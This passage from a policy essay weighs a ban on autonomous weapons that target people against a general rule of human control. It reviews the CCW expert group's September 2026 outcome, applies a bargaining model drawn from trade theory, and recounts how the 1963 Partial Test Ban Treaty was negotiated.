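|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on foot | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed if humans have enough control |
| Pickup with passengers | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed if humans have enough control |
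| Tank | Allowed | Allowed within limits on time, area and scale | Allowed if humans have enough control |
| Incoming missile | Allowed | Allowed within limits on time, area and scale | Allowed, probably with limits set in advance |

The top row shows why a narrow agreement may not simply be a first step toward a general one. Under a general human control rule, a state could keep a weapon that selects infantry by itself, as long as commanders limited it tightly enough. The ban covers fewer weapons but prohibits them outright. States could therefore adopt a general rule without the ban, though a two-tier treaty could include both.

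### Arguments for drawing the line at people

The ban is attractive as a first agreement because it needs less interpretation than a general rule of human control. Whether a target profile represents people depends on the weapon's design and settings. To decide whether a commander had enough control over an attack, lawyers would have to consider the terrain, the enemy, the time available and how well the commander understood the software, and they could disagree in good faith about each of these.

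There is also a legal reason to treat people differently from machines. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a soldier stops being a lawful target by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. The only outward sign may be raised hands or a motionless body. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. Using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender could also violate the ban on giving "no quarter" (leaving no survivors).

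Better software might weaken this argument. A classifier may one day recognise raised hands more reliably than a frightened young soldier does. Supporters of the ban who rely only on the error rate would then lose their case for it. This is one reason many supporters also make a moral argument, which would hold even if the software never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms "reduce people to data points", and that machines cannot understand the value of the lives they take.

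The moral argument has a weakness, however. Gunners who fire artillery at a map reference do not consider the worth of each person there either, so the objection must be to a machine selecting the target, and that also applies to the munition that selected the pickup. A supporter can reply that the munition selected among vehicles without assessing the passengers, whereas an anti-personnel weapon selects which people to kill. That difference is real, but it would matter little to the passengers.

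The ICRC is also concerned that police and other security forces may want such weapons once they exist, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals may also acquire or modify them. A CCW protocol would be poorly suited to policing, because the convention is about armed conflict. But a ban on developing the weapons would help in both policing and armed conflict, and the ICRC's sentence covers development as well as use.

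Armed forces may also give up less under this ban than under a general rule. Autonomy is most useful to them where humans are too slow. Singapore's delegate pointed out in the GGE that an air defence system may have only seconds to react, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. An anti-personnel ban would not cover such systems, nor would it cover anti-tank drones or weapons that home in on radars.

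### What the ban would miss

Armies would not easily give up autonomous weapons that target infantry, who hold trenches, clear buildings and operate drones of their own. In Ukraine, both armies use small drones to chase individual soldiers, and both jam the radio links that drone operators need. A drone that could complete an attack without a link would be very useful, so a ban would restrict armed forces more than the air defence example suggests.

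Drones would keep much of that usefulness under the ban. An operator can select a soldier on a screen while the link works and let the drone follow that soldier after the link fails. Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, quotes the American and GGE definitions, which cover only weapons that select their targets without human intervention, so they would exclude this drone. Armies would give up drones that search for soldiers nobody has yet seen.

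The line between these two cases is not entirely clear. According to a United Nations transcript, on the last day of the GGE's September session the chair recorded the Group's understanding that "specific group of targets", a phrase in its description of an autonomous weapon, means a group that the attacking side's own personnel have determined, such as "a particular formation". A system that itself chooses within a broader class still counts as autonomous. This seems to exclude a weapon sent against a specific formation from the description. If an anti-personnel ban used the same description, officers could arguably identify an enemy platoon and send a swarm to kill its members one after another without breaking the ban.

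The ban would also be hard to verify. A drone's target profile could be changed from vehicles to people from one day to the next, and an inspector would see no difference from the outside. Even if inspectors could read the software, finding that it recognises people would prove little, since a drone also needs that ability to avoid civilians. Investigators would have to establish what the software did with the information. Supporters can fairly answer that a general rule is no easier to verify, and that the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections either. The difficulty of verification is therefore a reason to expect cheating under any of the three rules, but not much of a reason to prefer one to another.

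The most serious objection is that the ban, taken alone, would add nothing to existing law on autonomous weapons that target buildings, buses or pickups, where civilians often are. It might even make such weapons more attractive, since a force barred from using autonomous weapons against soldiers directly could use them against the vehicles or buildings the soldiers are in. The law of war would still forbid attacks on civilian objects, but many governments doubt that it is specific enough for autonomous weapons.

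### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its set of elements by consensus on 4 September, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch called the result "monumental" a week later, at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, also records other delegations' views of the result.

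The elements almost certainly contain no prohibition on targeting people beyond those in existing law. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of the previous December, prohibited making civilians the object of an attack, as the law of war already does, but not combatants. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers asked in January for an explicit ban on systems that target people. The July draft still had none, and the ICRC complained that this omission, together with the loss of the limit to military objectives by nature, "significantly" undermined the text. The chair did not list a ban when going through the next draft's main changes on 3 September, or mention one when summarising the adopted elements.

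The restriction that would have protected the pickup was removed before the final session. The December draft asked states to "restrict their use to military objects". The ICRC treats this as a limit to objectives that are military by nature, although the draft's wording is looser. At the final session the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored, apparently without success.

On human control, the GGE agreed that control and human judgement are needed to uphold compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Italy's delegate added that humans may exercise them "directly or indirectly". The elements also list measures for putting this into practice. In the July draft, as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes it, these included:

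- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful;
- limits on what the weapon may attack and how often, for how long, over what area and on what scale;
- safeguards that stop the system from altering its own targets or mission settings without a human;
- a way to switch off or disable the weapon.

States disagreed over the order of the words. Earlier drafts referred to "human judgement and control". In 2025 the United States objected that human control was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war, and opposed putting the two concepts "in a single package", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Israel told the GGE that the phrase could suggest continuous human control over a system in operation. The chair then proposed "control and human judgment". Pakistan replied that if only the judgement was explicitly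 human, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. Norway regarded the older phrase as "already a major concession" and was sceptical of reversing it. It was willing to consider the new order if the rest of the package kept the substance.

"Meaningful human control" had dropped out of the text earlier. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, an article by a former member of the American delegation, says most states in the GGE wanted to require it at all times, but the requirement could not win consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes that a draft from November 2024 would have prohibited systems that operate without human control and judgement. If that prohibition had survived, the first tier of the text would have included a general rule of its own.

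Delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures were obligations. Israel wanted to introduce them with "where appropriate" and described them as practical tools. Canada also did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh, Pakistan and the ICRC wanted them to be requirements. Norway's delegate thought it "quite clever" that the chair's draft left the question open by making the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

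### What states removed, and who objected

Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The chair deleted the equivalent paragraph on 3 September, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, according to a UN transcript of that day's session. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum needed to move forward and warned against further cuts.

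States still made further cuts. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that the final version no longer referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, and failed to recognise the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. The ICRC had listed both among the parts states must keep. France was much happier with the result but also listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters as missing. Türkiye's statement on the afternoon of 4 September still seemed to refer to such a provision, so states probably removed it that evening. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" but did not name those delegations.

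Mexico, Panama and Cuba had similar complaints. Mexico wanted a clearer definition of human judgement and control, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying them. Cuba went further and said the two-tier approach itself was missing. France and Spain said the report confirms that approach. The report does contain both prohibitions and regulations, the structure France and Spain had in mind, but its prohibitions concern weapons and attacks that existing law already forbids. Of the ICRC's two proposed prohibitions, the one on targeting people was not in any of the final year's drafts, and on Brazil's account the closest equivalent to the one on unpredictable systems was dropped at the end.

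The states that had resisted stronger language were content, with some reservations. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as "critical advances in our collective thinking". Russia still saw no convincing argument for any new prohibition and said that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control. India warned against stigmatising emerging technologies. Türkiye joined the consensus but stated that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, and that the Group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

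### Part of a general rule or an alternative to it

The ban has not become an alternative to a general rule. Its main supporters still want it as the first tier of a treaty that also restricts other autonomous weapons, and have not offered to settle for the ban alone. In September, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC were both prepared to go ahead with a general text and add the ban later. Human Rights Watch told the GGE that prohibitions should extend to systems that target people but that this could "wait for negotiations". The ICRC called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for starting talks, even though it lacked the ban, which the ICRC considers indispensable in a final treaty.

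A ban on autonomous weapons that target people may be harder to get than a general rule, even though it is narrower. All the major military powers in the GGE accepted a general statement that control and human judgement are needed, partly because each can interpret it in its own way. The ban leaves less room for interpretation, since a government that signed it would have to give up an identifiable kind of weapon. Russia, for one, opposes new prohibitions of any sort. If states conclude only one of the two agreements in the next few years, it looks more likely to be a loose general text than the ban.

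The order of events that incrementalists expect could therefore be reversed, with a weak general text holding back a strong narrow one. Governments that want to keep anti-personnel systems could argue that the agreed language on human judgement already deals with the problem. There is no sign yet that a former supporter of the ban has changed sides on these grounds, and many supporters regard the September text as a minimum to build on. Midway through the Review Conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though the figure does not show how many of them would insist on the ban.

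For now, the ban depends on the fate of the broader treaty. JURIST reports that the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate one in November. The ICRC has already written the sentence that would add the ban to the treaty.

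## The bargaining logic: when a partial deal helps or blocks a full one

A government that has accepted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people already has part of what it wanted from a general rule of human control, so it may care less about getting the rest. But the ban may also have made the rest easier to get. Simple arithmetic shows when one effect outweighs the other.

### A state that decides twice

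Suppose one pivotal state could block a general rule, or leave it with little effect, by refusing to join. The rule's benefits to this state, B, are less danger from rivals' weapons and from accidents that escalate, and some political credit. Its disadvantages, C, include the capabilities the state gives up, the inspections it has to allow and the danger that others cheat. If the only alternative is no agreement, the state accepts the rule when B > C.

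A narrow deal brings the same state a benefit b at a cost c. It may also reduce the remaining cost of the general rule by a saving s, for example because officials have already worked out checks that both agreements need. Once the narrow deal is in force, the state compares only what is left. It goes on to the general rule if

B − b > C − c − s

If the general rule brings a state a benefit of B = 10 at a cost of C = 8, it is worth +2, so the state would accept it. Suppose the state first joins a narrow deal with a benefit of b = 6 and a cost of c = 1, which is worth +5. The rest of the general rule then offers a further benefit of 4 at a cost of 7. If the narrow deal does not lower that remaining cost (s = 0), the next step is worth −3, so the state stops and the narrow deal blocks the general rule. If the narrow deal lowers the remaining cost by s = 4, to 3, the next step is worth +1 and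 the state goes on.

With C = 12, the general rule was worth −2 to the state, so the state would never have accepted it. Supporters of the rule therefore lose nothing from the narrow deal. The table adds a fourth case, with B, b and c unchanged.

| Cost C | Saving s | General rule without the narrow deal | Next step after the narrow deal | Effect of the narrow deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | +2 | −3 | Ceiling |
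| 8 | 4 | +2 | +1 | A step on the way, but the state would have accepted the rule anyway |
| 12 | 0 | −2 | −7 | No general rule either way |
| 12 | 8 | −2 | +1 | Makes the general rule possible |

When C is 8 and s is 4, the narrow deal leads to the general rule, but it is a stepping stone in the strict sense only if it makes the rule arrive sooner. The narrow deal has to save a lot to win over a state that would otherwise have refused. When C is 12, for example, s must exceed 7, out of a remaining cost of 11.

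The condition is easier to interpret as B − C + s > b − c. The general rule's net value plus the saving must exceed the narrow deal's net value. A narrow deal is therefore most likely to block the general rule when it provides most of the benefit for little of the cost, which is the kind of deal diplomats naturally look for.

### Who loses when the pivotal state is content

Stopping at the narrow deal is rational for the pivotal state, which gets +5 from it and would have got only +2 from the general rule. The losers are governments that wanted the general rule more and people the narrow deal doesn't protect, such as passengers in a pickup that an autonomous weapon may still attack.

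Suppose the general rule is worth 8 to the other governments together and the narrow deal only 1. If the pivotal state stops at the narrow deal, it is better off by 3 and they are worse off by 7 than under the general rule. In principle, they could compensate it for going on to the general rule, perhaps with a concession on an unrelated treaty. Any compensation worth between 3 and 7 would leave both sides better off. In practice, Austria or Mexico has little to offer a major military power in return for giving up a weapon.

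Their other option is to refuse the narrow deal and offer the pivotal state only the general rule. The state will accept if C is 8, but if C is 12 there will be no agreement. If p is their estimate of the chance that C is 8, holding out is worth 8p to them and the narrow deal is worth 1, so they should hold out when p is above one in eight. If the narrow deal were worth 4 to them, p would have to be above one half. Governments should therefore be more willing to refuse an agreement that gives them little than one that protects many people. If they can return to the narrow deal after the larger talks fail, they lose only time by holding out.

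They cannot easily find out what C is. A state with C = 8 does better if others believe its C is 12, because they will then settle for the narrow deal it prefers. Russia may be refusing to consider any new prohibition because it would never accept a general rule, or because it is bargaining. If it gave up a narrow deal that it visibly wanted, that would be better evidence of its C.

The two narrow agreements differ a good deal in this respect. A leader gives up almost nothing by making a nuclear pledge, but the pledge also does little to protect anyone from conventional autonomous weapons. With b = 1 and c = 0, the next step in the C = 8 example is still worth +1. The pledge's military effects alone are too small to block a full agreement, but it could block one if governments earned enough political credit from it to satisfy a demand for action on military AI as a whole.

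An anti-personnel ban is worth more, but the formula exaggerates how much it would block a general rule, because it assumes that the rule would have supplied everything the ban does. As the table in the previous section showed, a general rule could still allow a weapon to select soldiers by itself under tight limits, so the ban provides some benefit that the rule would not. If the general rule would have supplied only 2 of the ban's 6 points of benefit, and the costs stay the same, the next step is worth 8 − 7 = +1 instead of −3, and a government that already has the ban still has a reason to want the general rule.

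### Building blocks and stumbling blocks in trade

Economists have studied a similar problem in trade since the early 1990s. When a few countries drop tariffs among themselves, they may move toward free trade with everyone or lose interest in it. Jagdish Bhagwati's work, including *Regionalism versus Multilateralism* (1992), helped frame the dispute over whether regional deals are "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks".

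In *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements*, Levy (1997) assumes that the median voter in each country decides first on a deal with one partner and then on global free trade. Trade gives this voter a wider range of products, but it also changes wages and the return on capital, sometimes to the voter's disadvantage. A deal between two similar countries adds variety with little effect on wages. A voter who would have preferred global free trade to no trade may then reject it because the existing deal is better. Levy finds that this is most likely when the two partners have similar proportions of labour and capital, and that a bilateral deal can never increase support for global free trade.

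The word "never" depends on the assumption in Levy's model that the first deal does nothing to make the second easier to reach (s = 0). Under that assumption, a worthwhile narrow deal can only raise the standard that the general one has to meet. This is too strong for weapons, because much of the difficulty of arms control lies in checking on rivals, and officials who have solved part of that problem may not need to solve it again. The rest of Levy's argument still applies, since a government compares a general rule with what it already has, which a good narrow deal improves.

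Foresight can keep a partial deal from blocking a full one. *Preferential Trade Liberalization*, a survey by the economist Arvind Panagariya, explains a simpler version of Levy's model without the gain in variety. If country A prefers global free trade but country B would stop at the bilateral deal, A's voters foresee this and reject the bilateral deal, so the global deal remains possible. This works because either partner can refuse the smaller deal. In the CCW, a supporter of the general rule could likewise block a protocol that contained only an anti-personnel ban. But that supporter could not have stopped Biden and Xi from agreeing on nuclear weapons, because they needed nobody else's consent.

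In Krishna's (1998) *Regionalism and Multilateralism*, lobbies rather than voters drive trade policy. Two of three countries form a free-trade area, and their firms gain sales in each other's markets. Some of those sales are taken from firms in the third country that produce more cheaply but still pay the tariff, which economists call trade diversion. Global free trade would give the members' firms access to the third country's market, but it would also end their protection at home from that country's firms. The more trade the first deal diverts, the more the members' firms stand to lose, and the more likely they are to block a global deal that was politically possible before. Krishna also finds that deals that divert trade are more likely to win political support in the first place.

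This second result should worry supporters of small steps on weapons. Suppose a state leads in munitions that target vehicles and fears cheap drones that target infantry. An anti-personnel ban removes the weapons it fears and leaves its lead intact. A general rule would then put that lead at risk and offer the state less in return, so it has more reason to oppose one than it did before the ban. A powerful state that can choose among narrow agreements will tend to favour one of this kind, so its enthusiasm for a particular text may be a reason for caution. The effect is probably stronger for weapons than for firms lobbying over profits, because profits can rise for every firm at once, whereas one state's military advantage is a disadvantage for its rival.

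Expectations can add to the problem. Panagariya describes a model by John McLaren in which firms that expect a regional bloc make irreversible investments suited to it, so fewer of them want global free trade by the time anyone proposes it. An army that expects nothing beyond an anti-personnel ban might similarly buy equipment and train crews around the autonomous weapons that the ban allows, which would make s negative in the formula.

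One trade model is more hopeful, but it applies poorly to weapons. In Richard Baldwin's "domino" theory, something makes membership of a bloc more profitable, and the most willing outsider joins. The larger bloc is more attractive to the next country, and this may continue until every country has joined. Baldwin assumes that members keep admitting countries that want to join. In a later model by Soamiley Andriamananjara, which Panagariya also covers, members' profits peak before the bloc includes all countries, so they stop admitting new members while outsiders still want to join.

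A weapons ban reverses these incentives. Members want outsiders to join, because each outsider keeps a weapon that the members have given up. Outsiders lose no market by staying out and may gain an advantage. To draw them in one after another, members would have to share a benefit only members could get, such as access to testing facilities, or refuse to buy arms from outsiders.

### What a record of kept promises is worth

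Incrementalists expect a first agreement to build trust, because each side sees that the other keeps its word. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, give a reason to doubt this. They were answering scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties with very little enforcement and concluded that enforcement hardly matters.

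Downs and colleagues compare treaties to the pieces a school orchestra chooses to play. An orchestra that rehearses less may make as few mistakes as before because it has switched to easier pieces. States also choose which treaties they sign, and if they mostly sign ones that ask for little, their good record of compliance will be little evidence of how they would behave under a demanding treaty. They measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

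The article supports this with a model of two countries that would each set tariffs of 100 per cent if they did not cooperate. Each gains if both cut tariffs, but gains more if it cheats while the other complies. The threat of a return to high tariffs deters cheating. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, the punishment has to last two periods. Even if it lasted for ever, the two countries could sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper.

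Downs and colleagues found that most arms control agreements since 1945 were shallow. The American–Soviet SALT II treaty of 1979, for instance, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The later treaties that made deep cuts had little enforcement, which counts against the argument. But they came as the Soviet system was collapsing, and the article leaves open how much the treaties themselves changed.

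In the bargaining model, s therefore depends partly on c. A state that never planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons learns and reveals almost nothing by keeping a promise not to. Its rivals cannot infer that it would also refrain from using autonomous drones while losing a battle. A promise that required a greater sacrifice would be better evidence, but the pivotal state would be less willing to make it.

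The tariff model is probably too optimistic about weapons. It assumes each country can see what the other charges and retaliate before losing much. Software that selects targets is much harder to observe, and a country might discover a rival's cheating only in war. By then the cheater may have a decisive advantage, and the threat to resume building the weapon would come too late. Retaliation still matters where both sides already have the means to carry it out. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical study from a Washington think tank, attributes restraint in wartime to fear of enemy reprisal, not to international disapproval.

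CNAS points out that the transparency that would reassure a rival may also reveal weaknesses in a state's own forces. This risk of verification belongs in C. If a narrow deal required inspections that revealed no weaknesses, and militaries learned that later inspections would be tolerable, s could be large even though the deal prohibited little.

### Few members first

Governments can also start with a small group of states instead of a small set of weapons. In 1996, Downs and colleagues raised the possibility that a treaty limited to states that would rarely need to break it could set stricter rules and enforce them. They developed the idea in a 1998 article, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. In their model, states differ in how much cooperation they want, and the members of an organisation choose a common level. If everyone joins at the start, the reluctant states hold that level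 down. Cooperation ends up deeper if the keenest states begin alone and admit others as they become more willing.

For autonomous weapons, this would mean a full rule among the states that want one, with others joining later. The argument that a smaller group can write a stronger text applies well here. In the GGE, the set of elements lost much of its content because reluctant military powers had to agree to it, and a smaller group would not have had to make those cuts. The argument that membership will then grow is weaker. The model depends on reluctant states becoming more willing to join, and a treaty among countries that mostly lack these weapons does little to reduce the burden of joining for those that have them.

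Such a treaty might not even count as a success. CNAS cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's view that a ban has not clearly succeeded if most states ratify it but the weapon's producers and users do not. Her standard is demanding, since a treaty might still influence outsiders through public opinion or their allies. But those influences would have to change B or C for a major power, and the model gives no reason to expect that.

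### Several states, changing technology and domestic politics

The argument so far has assumed that one state decides the outcome, but under the CCW's consensus rule any of several states can block a full agreement. If four doubtful states each had a 70 per cent chance of accepting one, independently of one another, the chance that all four accepted would be 24 per cent. Suppose a narrow deal satisfied one of them, and its chance of accepting the full agreement fell to 20 per cent. The overall chance would then fall to 7 per cent. If the narrow deal instead made that state certain to accept, the overall chance would rise only to 34 per cent, so the possible loss is larger than the possible gain.

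In practice, each state's decision depends on what it expects others to do. The United States would lose much less by giving up an autonomous weapon if China gave it up too, so each might refuse a general rule it would otherwise accept, for fear that the other won't join. A narrow deal between them, even one that requires little, could help by showing each that the other is willing to negotiate.

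The numbers also change with technology. If C is 8 today and rises by 1 a year as armies come to rely on autonomous weapons, it will reach B, which is 10, in two years, and the general rule will stop being acceptable. Supporters who need three years to negotiate that rule gain nothing by refusing a narrow deal now. But C could also fall, for instance if engineers make radio links that are hard to jam, so that requiring human approval no longer puts a drone at a disadvantage. A government that had stopped at a narrow deal might then accept the general rule. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, relative prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution together.

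Domestic politics is hard to represent with a single B and C. A president may get the credit for a narrow agreement while the army bears the costs of a wider one, and arms manufacturers may lobby against the wider one, as firms do in Krishna's model. A change of government can also change both values suddenly. The Trump administration's hostility to global governance of AI probably explains the American vote against the First Committee's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons better than any narrow agreement does.

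### Facts that would fix the terms

In its criteria for successful arms control, CNAS weighs a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness" and considers military value the most important factor. For the general rule, that value is a large part of C. Trials could measure some of it by flying the same drones against the same jamming, once with human approval of each target and once without. If the difference were small, a government that said human control would weaken its forces too much would probably be bargaining. If it were large, C would be high for any army that expects to fight under jamming, and a refusal would be easier to believe.

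B is harder to measure because it consists largely of fears. Governments' spending on defences against rivals' autonomous weapons might reveal some of it, although that spending can also reduce their need for an agreement. If autonomous weapons on both sides of a tense border repeatedly caused accidents by misreading each other, both governments would value a general rule more, and a nuclear pledge would satisfy little of that demand.

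The values of b and c depend on what each military would have done without the agreement. A state with no plans to automate the launch decision has a c near zero for the nuclear pledge. For the anti-personnel ban, analysts would need to know how often an army expects to send drones to find soldiers whom no operator has seen. If operators usually select the soldier first, the army gives up little by accepting the ban, but the ban also protects few people. Both armies in Ukraine could supply this information, though neither has much reason to publish it.

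The saving s depends on what officials would learn to check under a narrow agreement. Inspectors of nuclear command would study secret procedures at a few sites, and little of what they learned would help officials check thousands of cheap drones. An anti-personnel ban might save more. Investigators would need records showing which target profile a weapon used in a particular attack, and the same records could show whether it kept to limits on attacking vehicles and buildings. They would be less useful for judging whether a commander understood the situation well enough to be in control, so the ban would save more as a step toward a two-tier treaty with specific limits than as a step toward a broad requirement of human control.

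## The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the 33 years to a comprehensive ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but they remained free to test underground. They had spent nearly five years trying to ban every kind of test, and the preamble in the National Archives' *test ban treaty* describes them as "determined to continue negotiations to this end". A comprehensive ban opened for signature in September 1996. By then scientists had solved much of the technical problem that divided the governments in 1963, so the case is a good test of whether a narrow agreement makes a broader one easier to reach.

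### Fallout, protest and the moratorium of 1958

In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. Its designers expected a force of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive dust, or fallout, fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of a crew member. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American records with commentary, cites a later government study that tentatively linked 1950s fallout to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

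People protested in many countries. Britain's marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. The White House worried about its image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," President Dwight Eisenhower told his advisers in May 1954. He thought that accepting a halt to tests would put pressure on the Russians. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of them.

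Besides reducing fallout, a test ban was meant to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, since a country that cannot test will find it harder to build a reliable first bomb. President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and his advisers hoped a ban would slow China down. A ban on atmospheric tests would be enough to deal with fallout, but slowing the spread of weapons called for a ban on all tests, including underground ones.

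In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, which put pressure on the United States to do the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiations in Geneva on 31 October and soon stopped testing, after a rush of last-minute explosions. The moratorium lasted almost three years, though no treaty required it. The Soviet Union ended it on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States resumed underground tests within two weeks. At the end of October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The United States resumed atmospheric tests the following April.

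### Three inspections or eight

Air samples and sound waves reveal an atmospheric nuclear test from a great distance. An underground test produces mainly seismic waves, which seismologists in the 1950s could not always distinguish from those of a small earthquake. Experts from East and West who met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of tremors that remained suspicious.

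American data from an underground test series that autumn seemed to undermine the experts' report. US Air Force analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes than anyone had assumed, so inspectors would have many more tremors to check. The estimate was much too high, and it was partly why the United States took a harder line on inspections from early 1959. Soviet scientists disputed the estimate and some in the Air Force doubted it, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

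Even so, the two sides agreed on the outline of a much broader treaty in the spring of 1960. It would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which a moratorium would have covered. The leaders had only to settle the length of the moratorium and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended the chance of a deal.

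The records that Burr and Montford published show how the offers then moved. The numbers are inspections per year on Soviet territory.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None by the end of the year |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10, with private authority to settle at 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspections in principle, no number | None |

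The two sides never got closer than two inspections a year apart. Kennedy had authorised his arms control chief, William Foster, to accept five, but the Soviet negotiators wouldn't discuss any number above three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed he had already met the American demand. He said that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, which Dean denied. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

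The number of inspections was also the easiest part to compromise on. The two sides had not agreed how inspections would work, and Khrushchev regarded any inspector as a spy. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly because they would get "qualified observers" into a closed country.

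Kennedy could not have gone much lower either. He needed two-thirds of the Senate, where conservatives in both parties already thought his terms too soft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, opposed a full ban because they expected the Soviet Union to cheat underground and wanted the United States to keep testing. If they had testified against a treaty, it would have failed.

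### A partial ban that Moscow had refused since 1959

The partial ban was an old idea by 1963. According to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, Britain and the United States proposed a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests in April 1959 "as a first step" towards a full one. They tried again in August 1962 with two drafts, one for a full ban with inspections and the other for a partial ban without them. Khrushchev turned down the partial ban each time and held out for a ban on all tests.

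The nuclear powers carried out 176 atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962, more than in any other two-year period. A partial treaty signed in 1959 might have prevented most of them, though a government that broke a moratorium over Berlin might have left a treaty too. Holding out for a full ban did not bring one by 1963, so a case against the partial treaty signed that year needs to weigh these tests against whatever else the delay might have gained.

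The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which intended to test nuclear weapons whatever Moscow signed, and a test ban would isolate Beijing. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech and promised not to test in the atmosphere if others refrained. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed banning only the tests that could be detected without inspectors. When the American and British envoys reached Moscow on 15 July, they raised the full ban to show that they still preferred it. Khrushchev withdrew everything he had offered on inspections, and they turned to the partial ban. The negotiators finished after twelve days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

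The negotiators took some care to leave room for a full ban. Besides the promise in the preamble, Article I states that its rule on radioactive debris is "without prejudice" to a later treaty banning all tests, including underground ones (FCDO, 1964). But they set no deadline or schedule of meetings.

The deal suited Washington. In July 1962 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had advised Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would let the United States continue testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. After the Moscow talks McNamara told West Germany's chancellor that the treaty would leave America with "an atomic technology which the Soviets will never be able to obtain". In the bargaining model's terms, the United States gained a lot, gave up little, and had less reason to pursue a comprehensive ban.

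### The safeguards the Joint Chiefs obtained

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August 1963, supports the treaty as long as the government adopts four safeguards:

- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, to improve American weapons in every area that mattered;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
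- facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
- better means of detecting foreign tests.

Carl Kaysen, who worked on the treaty in Kennedy's White House, later called this a "high price". The third safeguard alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the safeguards were key to winning over the Senate, which approved the partial ban by 80 votes to 19.

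The Chiefs worried more about public opinion than about the weapons they would lose. They wrote that their "most serious reservations" concerned "a euphoria in the West" that would make people less willing to pay for defence. The safeguards were partly meant to prevent this by committing the government to a testing programme before public interest in defence could fade. Some disarmament campaigners later complained that public interest in their own cause had faded in much the same way.

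The safeguards probably made a full ban harder to some extent by giving the laboratories a guaranteed future. Without the treaty, though, the laboratories would have gone on testing both underground and in the air, and the Chiefs would have had no reason to want less money for them. The fourth safeguard worked in favour of a full ban because it paid for better sensors, and the lack of reliable detection was the main public argument against banning underground tests.

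### Tests, fallout and protest after the treaty

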